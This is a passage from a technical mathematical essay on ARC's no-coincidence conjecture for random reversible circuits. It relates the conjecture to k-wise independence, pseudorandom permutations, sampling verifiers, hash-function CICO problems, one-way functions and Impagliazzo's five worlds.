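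An exact verifier would also need a single algorithm to produce all the translations, whose number grows with $n$. Reduction-Regularity guarantees that each translation exists but does not give a way to find it.

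## What do pseudorandom permutations have to do with it?

ARC estimates how rarely property P holds by treating a random reversible circuit as a truly random permutation. This assumes that the circuits resemble random permutations in the ways that matter for P, even though they can compute only a tiny fraction of all permutations. There are $(2^{48})!$ permutations of 48-bit strings, but a 48-wire circuit of ARC's shape takes only 92,700 bits to specify.

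Mathematicians have proved that random reversible circuits resemble random permutations in one sense, called k-wise independence, and conjecture that they do in another, called pseudorandomness. Neither property implies the other. ARC cites the pseudorandomness conjecture when it argues that P is rare, but the argument works better with k-wise independence.

### k-wise independence

A truly random permutation sends any $k$ distinct inputs to $k$ distinct outputs, and every such list of outputs is equally likely. A random circuit is $\varepsilon$-approximately $k$-wise independent if, for any $k$ distinct inputs, the distribution of its list of outputs is within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of that uniform distribution. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. An observer who picks $k$ inputs in advance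 and sees their outputs therefore has an advantage of at most $\varepsilon$ in telling the circuit from a random permutation, regardless of computing power.

Block cipher designers care about this property because pairwise independence ($k = 2$) already defeats differential and linear cryptanalysis, two standard attacks that rely on statistical patterns in a cipher's outputs.

Timothy Gowers, who later named the no-coincidence principle, began the study of $k$-wise independence in random reversible circuits in 1996. The method takes a list of $k$ strings and applies a sequence of random three-bit gates, each acting on every string in the list. Each gate turns the list into another list, so the sequence is a random walk on such lists. The number of gates needed for approximate $k$-wise independence is the number of steps until the walk's position is almost uniform.

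Most proofs bound this number through the walk's spectral gap $\lambda$, the difference between the two largest eigenvalues of its transition matrix. On $N$ wires there are about $2^{Nk}$ lists, and the walk comes within $\varepsilon$ of uniform after roughly

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(Nk + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

steps. For ARC's circuits, $N = 3n$.

Gowers's bound was a high-degree polynomial. Shlomo Hoory, Avner Magen, Steven Myers and Charles Rackoff lowered it in 2004. Brodsky and Hoory lowered it again in *Simple Permutations Mix Even Better* (2008). They showed that a short sequence of gates can carry out any 3-cycle, a permutation that moves only three strings, and then compared the walk to one whose steps are 3-cycles. *More Efficient $k$-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities* (2024) replaced the spectral gap with a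 different measure of how fast a walk spreads. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, and its last column assumes a moderate fixed error.

| Result | Gates for k-wise independence | $N = 300$, $k = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gowers | $N^3k(N^2+k)(N^3+k)$ | $3 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Hoory, Magen, Myers and Rackoff | $N^3k^3$ | $2 \times 10^9$ |
| Brodsky and Hoory | $N^2k^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $10^6$ |
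| *More Efficient $k$-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities* | $Nk\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | 1,200 |

ARC's circuits with 300 wires have a million gates.

In the last two bounds, $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ multiplies everything else, so requiring a very small error makes them much larger. Brodsky and Hoory also prove a bound of order $N^2k(Nk + \log(1/\varepsilon))$, which only doubles even for an error of $2^{-Nk}$. It holds for every $k$ up to $2^N - 2$, the largest value that makes sense, because a circuit of three-bit gates on more than three wires always computes an even permutation. Once all but two of its outputs are known, this fact determines the last two, but it doesn't help when fewer are known.

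These results are for circuits in which each gate acts on three randomly chosen wires. *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* instead studies brickwork circuits, whose layers of gates act on neighbouring wires in a fixed pattern. With the wires in a line, a depth of $N$ times roughly $k^2$ gives k-wise independence with an error of $2^{-Nk}$. The two-dimensional version described earlier has a depth proportional to $\sqrt{N}$, but a larger error of $2^{-\sqrt{N}k}$. The dependence on $N$ is the best possible for these layouts, because pairwise independence fails if some wire cannot influence another, and a signal needs that many layers to cross the circuit.

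The proof for wires in a line uses a method from quantum physics that treats wires as a chain of particles and gates as interactions between neighbours. If a random permutation scrambles one large block of wires and another then scrambles an overlapping block, the $k$ strings end up almost as random as if every bit had been redrawn. This can fail when two of the strings agree on a whole block, but the walk soon leaves such positions.

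The result for wires in a line first appeared in a preprint by He and O'Donnell (2024), *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits*, which they withdrew in February 2025 and merged into the later paper. The preprint also claimed that, if one-way functions exist, some reversible circuits of a fixed polynomial size are secure against every polynomial-time observer, but the proof contained an error. The error does not affect the theorems about random gates, because the claim concerned circuits designed by the Luby–Rackoff method, which builds pseudorandom permutations from pseudorandom functions.

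### From k-wise independence to pseudorandomness

A pseudorandom permutation must look random to any observer that runs in polynomial time and makes any polynomial number of queries. Proving $k$-wise independence for larger $k$ cannot establish this, because $k$ random outputs on $N$ wires require about $Nk$ bits of randomness, and a random circuit contains no more randomness than the number of bits needed to specify it. ARC's circuits have 48 wires and take 92,700 bits to specify, so they cannot be $k$-wise independent beyond about $k = 1{,}930$.

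An observer with unlimited computing power could exploit this limit by checking every circuit against the permutation's outputs on 2,000 inputs. Those outputs carry 96,000 bits, so a truly random permutation would match one of the $2^{92{,}700}$ circuits with a probability of only about $2^{-3{,}300}$. If P equalled NP, a polynomial-time observer could determine whether any circuit matches, so a proof that random reversible circuits are pseudorandom would also prove that P and NP differ.

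Hoory, Magen, Myers and Rackoff conjectured that a sequence of independent random permutations is pseudorandom if it is close to four-wise independent and each permutation is local. A permutation is local if each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits.

Three-wise independence would not be enough, as the parity maps computed by circuits of NOT and CNOT gates show. A random permutation of this type is exactly three-wise independent, but it satisfies

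$$C(x \oplus y \oplus z) = C(x) \oplus C(y) \oplus C(z),$$

so four queries expose it. Exact independence is also hard to come by beyond this point. According to Alon and Lovett (2013), in *Almost k-Wise vs. k-Wise Independent Permutations, and Uniformity for General Group Actions*, efficient constructions of exactly k-wise independent permutations are known for $k = 2$ and $k = 3$ but not for $k \ge 4$, so results about larger $k$ settle for a small error.

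*Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* reports that, as of February 2025, every known efficient attack on permutations built from local gates failed once the permutations were approximately four-wise independent. If the conjecture were true, two-dimensional brickwork circuits would be pseudorandom at a depth of about $\sqrt{N}$.

In December 2025, Dujmovic, Pelecanos and Tessaro disproved it in *When Simple Permutations Mix Poorly*. They constructed a local random permutation that becomes four-wise independent when repeated but never becomes pseudorandom, and they did the same for $k$-wise independence for every constant $k$. Their permutation is specially designed, and they do not claim an attack on circuits of uniformly random gates. The conjecture that those circuits are pseudorandom therefore remains open, but $k$-wise independence is no longer a general reason to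 believe it. The main evidence for it is that no attack is known.

Cryptographers still build on assumptions of this kind. For example, in *How to Encrypt with Random Reversible Circuits*, Canetti, Luo and Zhang (2026) base public-key encryption on a block cipher that they assume is pseudorandom in a strengthened sense.

### Pseudorandomness alone does not make P rare

Hilton called the rarity of P a "very weak consequence" of the conjecture that random reversible circuits are pseudorandom permutations. But the rarity of P doesn't follow if pseudorandomness has its usual meaning of security against polynomial-time observers.

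Suppose that half of all random circuits had P. A polynomial-time observer could not reliably detect this by running the circuit on inputs that end in $n$ zeros and checking for too few violating inputs. Each trial on a truly random permutation finds a violating input with probability only $2^{-n}$, so the observer would almost always see none, whether or not the circuit had P.

In fact, any pseudorandom permutation $g$ on $3n$ bits can be turned into another one, $F$, that almost always has P. The construction goes through every string $u$ of $2n$ bits and looks at three inputs that begin with $u$:

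$$x_0 = (u, 0\ldots00), \quad x_1 = (u, 0\ldots01), \quad x_2 = (u, 0\ldots10).$$

If $g(x_0)$ does not end in $n$ zeros, $F$ agrees with $g$ on $x_0$, $x_1$ and $x_2$. If it does, $x_0$ is a violating input, and $F$ swaps the outputs of $x_0$ and $x_1$, unless $g(x_1)$ also ends in $n$ zeros, in which case $F$ swaps the outputs of $x_0$ and $x_2$ instead.

$F$ is still a permutation, and computing it takes at most three runs of $g$. It lacks P only if, for some $u$, all three outputs end in $n$ zeros. For each of the $2^{2n}$ choices of $u$, this has probability about $2^{-3n}$, so $F$ lacks P with probability at most about $2^{-n}$. The estimate requires the outputs of $g$ to be three-wise independent. Applying a random parity map of the kind above before $g$ ensures this and keeps $g$ pseudorandom.

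An observer can tell $F$ from $g$ only by trying an input whose output has changed, and each attempt has about a $2^{-n}$ chance of succeeding. So if $g$ is pseudorandom, $F$ is too. Pseudorandomness against polynomial-time observers is therefore compatible with P holding almost always.

A stronger form of the conjecture would be enough. An observer who makes $5 \times 2^n$ trials finds a violating input in a random permutation 99.3% of the time. If even such observers could not tell random circuits from random permutations, at most about 0.7% of circuits could have P. But this assumes security against exponentially long attacks, which is much more than the usual definition requires.

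### Pairwise independence does make P rare

The mean and variance of $X$, the number of violating inputs, can give a bound on the share of circuits with P. A single layer of ARC's circuit already makes the output on any one input exactly uniform, because a uniformly random three-bit bijection is equally likely to send a given string to each of the eight strings. Each of the $2^{2n}$ inputs ending in $n$ zeros is therefore violating with probability $2^{-n}$, so the mean of $X$ is exactly $2^n$.

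The variance depends on pairs of inputs. A random permutation makes two given inputs both violating with probability slightly below $2^{-2n}$. If the circuit is pairwise independent with error $\varepsilon$, this probability is at most $2^{-2n} + \varepsilon$. There are fewer than $2^{4n}$ ordered pairs, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) \le 2^n + 2^{4n}\varepsilon.$$

Chebyshev's inequality bounds the chance that a random quantity strays far from its mean. Since $X = 0$ is a deviation of $2^n$, it gives

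$$\Pr[X = 0] \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{2^{2n}} \le 2^{-n} + 2^{2n}\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 2^{-3n}$, the share of circuits with P is at most $2 \times 2^{-n}$. The share tends to zero whenever $\varepsilon$ shrinks faster than $2^{-2n}$. The argument does not apply to the modified permutation $F$, because its outputs deviate from uniform by about $2^{-n}$. A polynomial-time observer cannot detect this deviation, but it is far too large for Chebyshev's inequality to give a useful bound.

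Some theorems about random circuits have errors too large for this argument. For pairs, the two-dimensional theorem in *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* has an error of $2^{-2\sqrt{3n}}$. At $n = 100$ this is about $2^{-35}$, while the argument needs an error well below $2^{-200}$. The theorem for wires in a line has an error of $2^{-6n}$, which is easily small enough, and its depth is proportional to $n$, far less than ARC's $n^2$ layers. However, its gates act only on neighbouring wires.

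Under a lemma of Brodsky and Hoory, which comes closer to ARC's wiring, about $N \log N \log(1/\varepsilon)$ gates on randomly chosen wires give pairwise independence up to error $\varepsilon$. An error of $2^{-3n}$ then takes on the order of $n^2\log n$ gates, and ARC's circuits have $n^3$. But the lemma does not literally cover ARC's distribution. Its circuits apply gates one at a time, and each gate changes a single bit according to the values of others, while each of ARC's layers applies $n$ arbitrary three-bit bijections at once to separate groups of wires.

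### Closing the gap for ARC's wiring

For pairs of inputs, ARC's distribution is simple enough to analyse directly. We run a random circuit on two different inputs and, after each layer, mark every wire on which the runs differ.

If none of the three wires entering a gate is marked, none is marked afterwards. If at least one is marked, the wires marked afterwards form a uniformly random nonempty subset of the three, because a uniformly random bijection sends two different strings to a uniformly random pair of different strings. The seven nonempty subsets contain 12 wires in total, so the average number of marks is $12/7$. The values in the first run are uniform and independent of the marks, so the two outputs are as close to the ideal as the final set of marks is to a uniformly random nonempty set.

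If a fraction $p$ of the wires is marked, the next layer changes this fraction to about

$$\tfrac{4}{7}\left(1 - (1-p)^3\right).$$

When $p$ is small, it grows by a factor of about $12/7$ per layer. It then levels off at one half, the value for random outputs. With 300 wires, and ignoring random fluctuations, one mark becomes about 147 after 14 of the 10,000 layers.

The marks must also stop depending on where they started. To check this, we can follow two different starting sets of marks through the same random groupings of wires. If both sets reach a gate, we give them the same random marks on its outputs. If neither does, its wires stay unmarked in both. The sets can then differ on a gate's outputs only if exactly one of them reached that gate.

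Each such gate leaves an average of $12/7$ wires marked in one set and not in the other. One of these wires causes another difference in the next layer only if the other set has no marks on its two new neighbours. Once about half the wires are marked, the chance of this is about $1/4$. The expected number of gates where the sets differ thus falls by a factor of roughly

$$\tfrac{12}{7} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{3}{7}$$

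per layer, and the two sets probably become identical within a number of layers proportional to $\log n$.

If they do not, the same argument applies to the next stretch of layers, so each stretch at least halves the chance that they still differ. ARC's $n^2$ layers contain on the order of $n^2/\log n$ such stretches. The pairwise error is therefore at most $2^{-cn^2/\log n}$ for some constant $c > 0$, which is far below $2^{-3n}$ when $n$ is large. A complete proof would also have to bound the fluctuations while there are few marks. This should be routine, because a bijection never sends two different strings to the same string, so the marks cannot die out.

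The share of random circuits with P is then at most about $2^{-n}$ for large $n$, which at $n = 40$ would be less than one in a trillion. This agrees with Neyman's guess that the share is exponentially small and that combinatorics could prove it. The two readings of ARC's 99% therefore also become equivalent as $n$ grows, without any unproved assumption about pseudorandomness.

### How much rarer than the bound is P?

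Larger values of $k$ give stronger bounds. With four-wise independence and a small enough error, the fourth power of the deviation can replace its square in Chebyshev's argument, and the bound falls to about $3 \times 2^{-2n}$. For larger even $k$, the bound is roughly $(k/2^n)^{k/2}$, up to a constant factor.

The best theorem quoted in *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* for randomly placed gates says that about $N^2k$ gates, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to reach an error of $2^{-Nk}$. If the same rate held for ARC's wiring, its $n^3$ gates would be enough for $k$ close to $n$, and the share of circuits with P would be at most $2^{-n^2}$, up to constant and logarithmic factors in the exponent.

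It cannot be much smaller than that, because the circuits that always flip one of the last $n$ wires alone make up a share of at least $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 35^{-n^2}$, or about $2^{-5.1n^2}$. ARC's estimate of $e^{-2^n}$ is far smaller, since $2^n$ soon outgrows any multiple of $n^2$. The estimate is therefore wrong for these circuits, and no theorem about independence could confirm it.

### Can a verifier succeed by only running the circuit?

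ARC would want to revise its conjecture if a verifier that only sampled inputs satisfied it, because such a verifier would not show why P holds. If $V$ can run $C$ on any input and read the advice string $\pi$, but cannot see the gates of $C$, then it needs exponentially many runs to work for truly random permutations.

To see why, choose a permutation $F$ at random from all those with P. $V$ must accept $F$ with some advice string $\pi$. Now change $F$ into a typical permutation $G$ as follows:

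1. Draw a number $J$ that is distributed like the number of violating inputs of a random permutation. On average, $J$ is $2^n$.
2. Choose $J$ inputs at random from the $2^{2n}$ that end in $n$ zeros.
3. Choose another $J$ inputs at random from the $2^{2n}$ whose outputs under $F$ end in $n$ zeros. Because $F$ has P, no input can appear in both groups.
4. Pair each input from the first group with one from the second, and swap their outputs.

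The resulting permutation $G$ has exactly $J$ violating inputs. The construction treats all inputs ending in $n$ zeros alike and all other inputs alike, and it does the same for outputs, so $G$ is a uniformly random permutation.

Give $V$ the same advice $\pi$, but let it run $G$ instead of $F$. It behaves exactly as before unless it tries an input whose output has changed. Any given input is among the changed ones with probability at most $2^{2n}$ divided into the average of $J$, which is $2^{-n}$. If $V$ makes $q$ runs, it misses every change except with probability at most

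$$\frac{q}{2^n}.$$

With $n = 40$ and a million runs, this probability is less than one in a million. $V$ therefore accepts almost every random permutation, even though almost all of them lack P. To reject 99% of them, $V$ would need at least $0.99 \times 2^n$ runs, or about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ at $n = 40$. Longer advice does not help, because the argument places no limit on the length of $\pi$. Running the permutation backwards does not help either, because each backward run also has at most a $2^{-n}$ chance of meeting a change.

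Complexity theorists have studied random permutations in this way since 1981, when Charles Bennett and John Gill considered algorithms that can apply a random permutation in a single step. They proved that, with probability 1, some problems whose yes-answers and no-answers both have short proofs have no polynomial-time solution in this setting. *Random Permutations in Computational Complexity* (Hitchcock, Sekoni and Shafei, 2025) extended this result to every individual permutation whose values no polynomial-time betting strategy can profitably predict. Property P differs from these problems because only its no-answers have short proofs in this setting.

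### Circuits are not arbitrary permutations

The limit on sampling does not automatically apply to reversible circuits, because $V$ only has to accept circuits with P, and a typical permutation with P has no small circuit. A circuit also has a short description, which $\pi$ can contain.

For example, $\pi$ could include a complete list of gates. $V$ could run the listed circuit and $C$ on the same 2,000 inputs and, if all the outputs matched, analyse the listed gates. At $n = 16$ those outputs carry more bits than a circuit's description, so we would expect few circuits that compute a different permutation to match a typical random $C$. $V$ would then have a description of $C$ without looking at its gates. The argument rules out a verifier that treats $C$ as an arbitrary permutation. A successful verifier has to use a description of the circuit, from either $C$ itself or $\pi$.

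That loophole requires advice. Suppose a polynomial-time test without advice accepted every efficiently computable permutation with P and rejected 99% of random permutations. It would almost always accept the modified permutation $F$, which swaps a few outputs of a pseudorandom permutation to remove the violating inputs. The test would then distinguish $F$ from a random permutation, which is impossible if $F$ is pseudorandom, so no such test exists if pseudorandom permutations do. Extending this to ARC's setting would also require building $F$ from reversible gates on exactly $3n$ wires, with no extra wires for scratch work.

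These results make it unlikely that a simple sampling test, like the seven-input test that made ARC's one-output-bit version trivial, could satisfy the conjecture for reversible circuits. They do not rule out a verifier that uses the circuit's gates to choose which inputs to try. If the gates of a typical random circuit made it easy to find a violating input, $V$ could search for one, reject if it found one and accept otherwise. This verifier would satisfy ARC's conjecture without any advice.

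## What would a refutation prove about cryptography?

A refutation would show that violating inputs of a random reversible circuit are hard to find, even given the circuit's full list of gates. This hardness would be enough to build a one-way function. A typical circuit has about $2^n$ violating inputs among $2^{2n}$ candidates, and if these were easy to find from the gates, the conjecture would be trivially true.

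### The same search in hash functions

Cryptographers already knew this problem from hash functions, which turn a message of any length into a short fingerprint. The Keccak Team's *Keccak main 1.1*, a design document for the hash function that became the SHA-3 standard, calls it the constrained-input constrained-output (CICO) problem. Given a permutation $f$ of $b$-bit strings, a set $X$ of allowed inputs and a set $Y$ of allowed outputs, the task is to find an $x$ in $X$ such that $f(x)$ is in $Y$. The weight of a set, $w(X) = b - \log_2|X|$, counts the bits of constraint it imposes, and the expected number of solutions is

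$$2^{\,b-w(X)-w(Y)}.$$

For property P, $b = 3n$ and both weights are $n$, which gives $2^n$ violating inputs. Trying allowed inputs until one maps to an allowed output takes about $2^{w(Y)}$ runs of $f$, and working backwards from allowed outputs takes about $2^{w(X)}$, so both methods take about $2^n$ runs for P.

Keccak is a sponge function. It keeps a state of $r + c$ bits that starts at zero, adds each $r$-bit message block to the first $r$ bits modulo 2, and applies a fixed public permutation after each block. With $r = 2n$ and $c = n$, a violating input is a message block $m$ that returns the last $c$ bits to zero. The state is then $(y, 0^n)$ for some $y$, so the two-block message $m, m'$ leads to the same state as the single block $y \oplus m'$. Apart from the rules for padding messages, these two messages have the same hash, which makes them a collision. Here $c$ is a third of the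 state, close to the 32% in SHA3-256, where $c = 512$ and the state has 1,600 bits. But a generic search finds collisions after about $2^{n/2}$ trials, so violating inputs can remain hard to find after collisions have become easy.

The public attacks on Keccak are on weakened versions. The Keccak Team's *The Keccak Crunchy Crypto Collision and Pre-image Contest* offers challenges on versions with 1 to 12 rounds, while the standard uses 24. The Keccak Team reports that one solution to a five-round challenge took about $2^{61}$ runs of the five-round permutation, or around seven days on 3,000 core-groups of a Sunway supercomputer. The attack followed symmetric states through the rounds, and circuits built from random gates on random wires don't have that symmetry.

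Newer hash functions for cryptographic proof systems work with elements of a large finite field instead of bits, and their algebraic simplicity exposes them to different attacks. *BenX* (2026) proposes a permutation of this kind and uses a version of CICO with $k$ free input elements and $k$ output elements that must be zero. It turns this problem into a system of polynomial equations to estimate how much computation an attack would take. According to Bak, Bariant and colleagues (2025), the security of many such hash functions depends on CICO being hard, and algebraic attacks have improved notably in recent years, but mainly when only one output element must be zero. If there is also just one free input element, the attacker only has to find a root of a polynomial in one variable.

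ARC's circuits can also be written as systems of polynomial equations. Each output bit of a three-bit bijection equals 1 on exactly four of the eight inputs. Because four is even, the bit's polynomial has no term of degree 3, so it is at most quadratic in the inputs. With one unknown for each free bit at the input and after each layer, a circuit gives $3n^3$ quadratic equations in $3n^3 + n$ unknowns. At $n = 100$, that is 3,000,000 equations in 3,000,100 unknowns. Solving quadratic systems is NP-hard in general, but this does not show that the systems from random circuits are hard to solve.

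### What pseudorandomness leaves open

Violating inputs could be easy to find even if random reversible circuits are pseudorandom permutations. In the definition that He and O'Donnell use, the attacker can only query the permutation. An attacker who has the gates can also stop the circuit at any layer, simplify parts of it, or solve equations for its intermediate values. They can run it backwards too, but that doesn't help by itself.

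Any pseudorandom permutation $g$ on $3n$ bits can be changed slightly so that it stays pseudorandom but its description reveals a violating input. The new permutation $F$ sends $(u, 0^n)$ to $(v, 0^n)$, where $u$ and $v$ are random strings of $2n$ bits. The input that $g$ sends to $(v, 0^n)$ receives the output that $g$ gives to $(u, 0^n)$, and $F$ agrees with $g$ everywhere else. An observer has only about a $2^{-2n}$ chance per query of noticing the change, so $F$ is also pseudorandom. But the description of $F$ contains $u$, so anyone who reads it learns the violating input $(u, 0^n)$.

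Researchers have proved limits on attackers who can only query the permutation, even with a quantum computer. Carolan and Poremba (2024), in *Quantum One-Wayness of the Single-Round Sponge with Invertible Permutations*, proved that for the search on a truly random permutation of $2n$ bits, an algorithm making $T$ quantum queries, forwards or backwards, succeeds with probability at most proportional to $T^2/2^n$. Cojocaru, Hhan and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Lifting for Invertible Permutations and Ideal Ciphers*, extended such bounds to any relation between inputs and outputs. With ARC's $3n$ wires, a single query still succeeds with probability $2^{-n}$, so the bound is again proportional to $T^2/2^n$. At $n = 100$, a quantum attacker needs about $2^{50}$ queries and a classical one about $2^{100}$.

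Carolan and Poremba's proof converts worst-case hardness into average-case hardness. It takes the same kind of permutation as ARC's reduction from Circuit-SAT and composes it with a random permutation on each side. Both random permutations send strings ending in $n$ zeros to strings ending in $n$ zeros. The result is uniformly random among permutations with the same number of solutions. A similar conversion for circuits would show that random circuits are as hard as the worst ones. But the two random permutations have no small circuits, and any small circuits used in their place would have to make the combined list of gates look like that of a random circuit.

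Cryptographers often trust query bounds anyway. Cojocaru and colleagues describe a common working rule that, for natural applications, the bound for a random permutation is also right for the best real permutation. They add that the known exceptions are often contrived, as $F$ is. Nobody has shown that the rule holds for ARC's circuits.

### An easy search makes the conjecture trivial

Suppose a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm $A$ finds a violating input for 99% of random circuits. Then $V$ can ignore $\pi$ and run $A$ on $C$, rejecting if $A$ finds a violating input and accepting otherwise. A circuit with P has no violating input for $A$ to find, so $V$ meets both requirements.

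The coNP-hardness of deciding P is no obstacle, since $V$ may be wrong about the rare circuits that encode hard formulas.

We can construct $V$ explicitly without knowing $A$ by using Leonid Levin's universal search, which runs many programs in parallel and checks their outputs. For a fixed $k$, let $V$ run the first $|C|$ programs from a standard list for $|C|^k$ steps each, where $|C|$ is the size of the circuit, and reject if any of them outputs a violating input. If some program on the list solves the search within $|C|^k$ steps, $V$ will run it for every sufficiently large circuit and can use brute force for the finitely many smaller sizes, so $V$ satisfies the conjecture.

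Such a verifier would not explain why a circuit has P. The Alignment Research Center thinks unsatisfying reasons are more likely to make its conjecture true than false, and an easy search would be one such reason.

### Turning a hard search into a one-way function

ARC's post does not discuss what follows if the search is hard, but the definitions lead to a candidate one-way function $f$. It works as follows:

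1. Take a random circuit $C$ of ARC's shape and a random input $x$ that ends in $n$ zeros.
2. Run $C$ on $x$ and note which of the last $n$ output bits are 1.
3. Add a NOT gate at the end of each of those wires, and absorb it into the gate in the last layer that acts on that wire.
4. Output the resulting circuit $C'$, without $x$.

Step 3 preserves the circuit's shape, because a three-bit bijection followed by NOT gates is also one of the 40,320 three-bit bijections. $C'$ sends $x$ to a string ending in $n$ zeros, so $x$ is a violating input of $C'$.

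To invert $f$ on $C'$, an attacker must find some pair $(C, x)$ that $f$ maps to $C'$. The $x$ in any such pair is a violating input of $C'$. Conversely, for any violating input $x$ of $C'$, $f$ maps the pair $(C', x)$ to $C'$, because there is nothing to flip. Inverting $f$ on $C'$ is therefore exactly as hard as finding a violating input of $C'$.

The conjecture is about uniformly random circuits, though, and $f$ favours circuits with many violating inputs. Let $D$ be a circuit with $X$ violating inputs. For $f$ to output $D$, $x$ must be one of those $X$ inputs, while the starting circuit may differ from $D$ by any of the $2^n$ patterns of NOT gates on the last $n$ wires. So $X \times 2^n$ pairs lead to $D$. If there are $M$ circuits in total, there are $M \times 2^{2n}$ pairs, and

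$$\Pr[f \text{ outputs } D] = \frac{X \times 2^n}{M \times 2^{2n}} = \frac{1}{M} \times \frac{X}{2^n}.$$

The average of $X$ is $2^n$. So $f$ is twice as likely as a uniform draw to produce a given circuit with twice the average number of violating inputs, and it never produces a circuit with P.

At $n = 1$, where a circuit is a single three-bit gate, the difference is easy to see:

| Violating inputs | Share of random gates | Share of outputs of $f$ |
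|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/70 | 0 |
| 1 | 16/70 | 8/70 |
| 2 | 36/70 | 36/70 |
| 3 | 16/70 | 24/70 |
| 4 | 1/70 | 2/70 |

The total variation distance between the two distributions is 9/70, or about 13%. It shrinks quickly as $n$ grows because the pairwise independence of ARC's circuits means that nearly all of them have close to $2^n$ violating inputs. In general, if $X$ is the number of violating inputs, the distance is half the average of $|X/2^n - 1|$, which is at most half the standard deviation of $X/2^n$. This bound is about $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2^{-n/2}$, or less than one in a million at $n = 40$.

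The same weighting appears in Carolan and Poremba's work on sponge functions. They shift a permutation's outputs so that a chosen input becomes a solution, and show that each permutation then occurs in proportion to its number of solutions. The average number of solutions in their problem is only 1, so the weighting removes the many permutations that have none. In ARC's problem the average is $2^n$, so planting one solution makes almost no difference.

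If a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm inverts at least 99.5% of the outputs of $f$ for all large $n$, it finds violating inputs for more than 99% of random circuits. A verifier that runs this algorithm and accepts when it finds no violating input then satisfies the conjecture. So if the conjecture is false, every deterministic polynomial-time algorithm fails to invert more than 0.5% of the outputs of $f$ for infinitely many $n$.

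Cryptographers call a function weakly one-way if every efficient inverter fails on a noticeable share of outputs. Andrew Yao's construction strengthens such a function by applying it to many independent inputs, so that an attacker has to invert every copy. An attacker who treats 10,000 copies separately, with a 0.5% chance of failing on each, inverts them all with a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. Yao's theorem shows that any efficient attack's chance of success becomes negligible as the number of copies grows.

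### Input sizes and coin tosses

The usual definition of a one-way function is slightly stronger than this, since it requires the function to be hard to invert at every sufficiently large size. If the conjecture is false, each verifier must fail at infinitely many $n$, because brute force could repair a finite number of failures. But there could be long stretches of easy sizes between those failures. A cipher built from $f$ might be secure at $n = 1{,}000$ and insecure at $n = 1{,}001$. A refutation showing that every verifier fails at all large $n$ would avoid this problem.

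One-way functions must also resist randomised attackers, whereas ARC's $V$ is deterministic. $V$ cannot take random bits from $\pi$, because under the average-case requirement no $\pi$ may make $V$ accept. Even a good randomised search fails for some sequences of random bits, and $V$ would accept if $\pi$ were any one of them.

A pseudorandom generator can supply the coins instead. If some problem solvable in exponential time requires exponentially large circuits, a standard theorem gives a generator that stretches very short seeds into strings that work as well as real coin tosses. There are only polynomially many seeds, so $V$ can try them all and reject if any run finds a violating input. An inverter that succeeds 99.8% of the time overall must succeed more than half the time on at least 99.6% of the circuits that $f$ outputs, and for each of these circuits, some seed makes the inverter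 succeed. Under this circuit-size assumption, a refutation would therefore produce a function that also resists randomised inverters.

Relaxing the conjecture avoids the need for the assumption. For each $n$, some sequence of coin tosses works for at least as large a share of circuits as the average sequence does, but an algorithm may have no efficient way to find it. One relaxed version gives $V$ such a sequence for every $n$. Another lets $V$ toss coins and counts the 99% over circuits and coins together. Both versions are easier to satisfy than ARC's, and refuting either one would rule out randomised inverters at infinitely many sizes without needing a generator.

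### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds that are consistent with what complexity theorists can prove, and gave each a name. *The Observer World* (2026) restates their definitions, and the argument about $f$ determines what happens to ARC's conjecture in three of them:

| World | What holds there | ARC's conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | The classes P and NP are equal | True: $V$ can decide property P directly |
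| Heuristica | NP has hard problems, but none are hard on average | True: violating inputs are easy to find in most random circuits |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist | True: inverting $f$ finds violating inputs |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography does not | Unknown |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists | Unknown |

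The conditions about input sizes and coins apply to Heuristica and Pessiland, but not to Algorithmica.

In Heuristica, the circuits that encode difficult formulas may remain difficult, but random circuits do not. It is less obvious that random circuits are easy in Pessiland, where some random problems are hard. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) says Pessiland's hard problems lack the structure that secure cryptography needs. Nobody there can efficiently generate a hard problem together with its solution, because doing so would give a one-way function. Since $f$ generates a circuit together with a violating input, the circuits it produces must be easy. For large $n$ they are almost indistinguishable from random circuits, so random circuits must be easy too.

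A refutation of the conjecture would thus place the real world in Minicrypt or Cryptomania, subject to those two conditions. Most cryptographers believe that public-key cryptography is secure, which would put us in Cryptomania, but nobody has ruled out even Algorithmica. An unconditional refutation would have to separate P from NP, show that some NP problem is hard on average, and produce a function hard to invert. By the earlier argument, it would also separate NP from coNP. Each of these results is far beyond present methods.

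### Why one-way functions do not refute the conjecture

Conversely, the existence of one-way functions is not known to imply that the conjecture is false. If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, and no known theorem rules out that NP = coNP and one-way functions both hold. In that case, every circuit with property P would have a short proof of it, even though an efficient algorithm might be unable to find either the proofs or the inputs that violate P. Deriving the falsity of ARC's conjecture from one-way functions alone would therefore also show that one-way functions imply NP ≠ coNP, which would be a major theorem.

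It is also unclear whether the existence of some one-way function would make this particular search hard. Results on related problems suggest that a general proof would be difficult to find. In a total NP search problem, every instance has a short, checkable solution. Finding violating inputs comes close to this, since almost every random circuit has one. *One-Way Functions vs. TFNP* (Folwarczný, Göös and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers conjecture that one-way functions cannot be used to show that any total NP search problem is hard through a black-box reduction, which uses the function only by running it. In 1998 Daniel Simon proved that no black-box reduction from one-way functions yields collision-resistant hash functions, and the 2023 paper rules out a large class of black-box reductions for total problems in general. These results do not rule out proofs that use the function's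 code.

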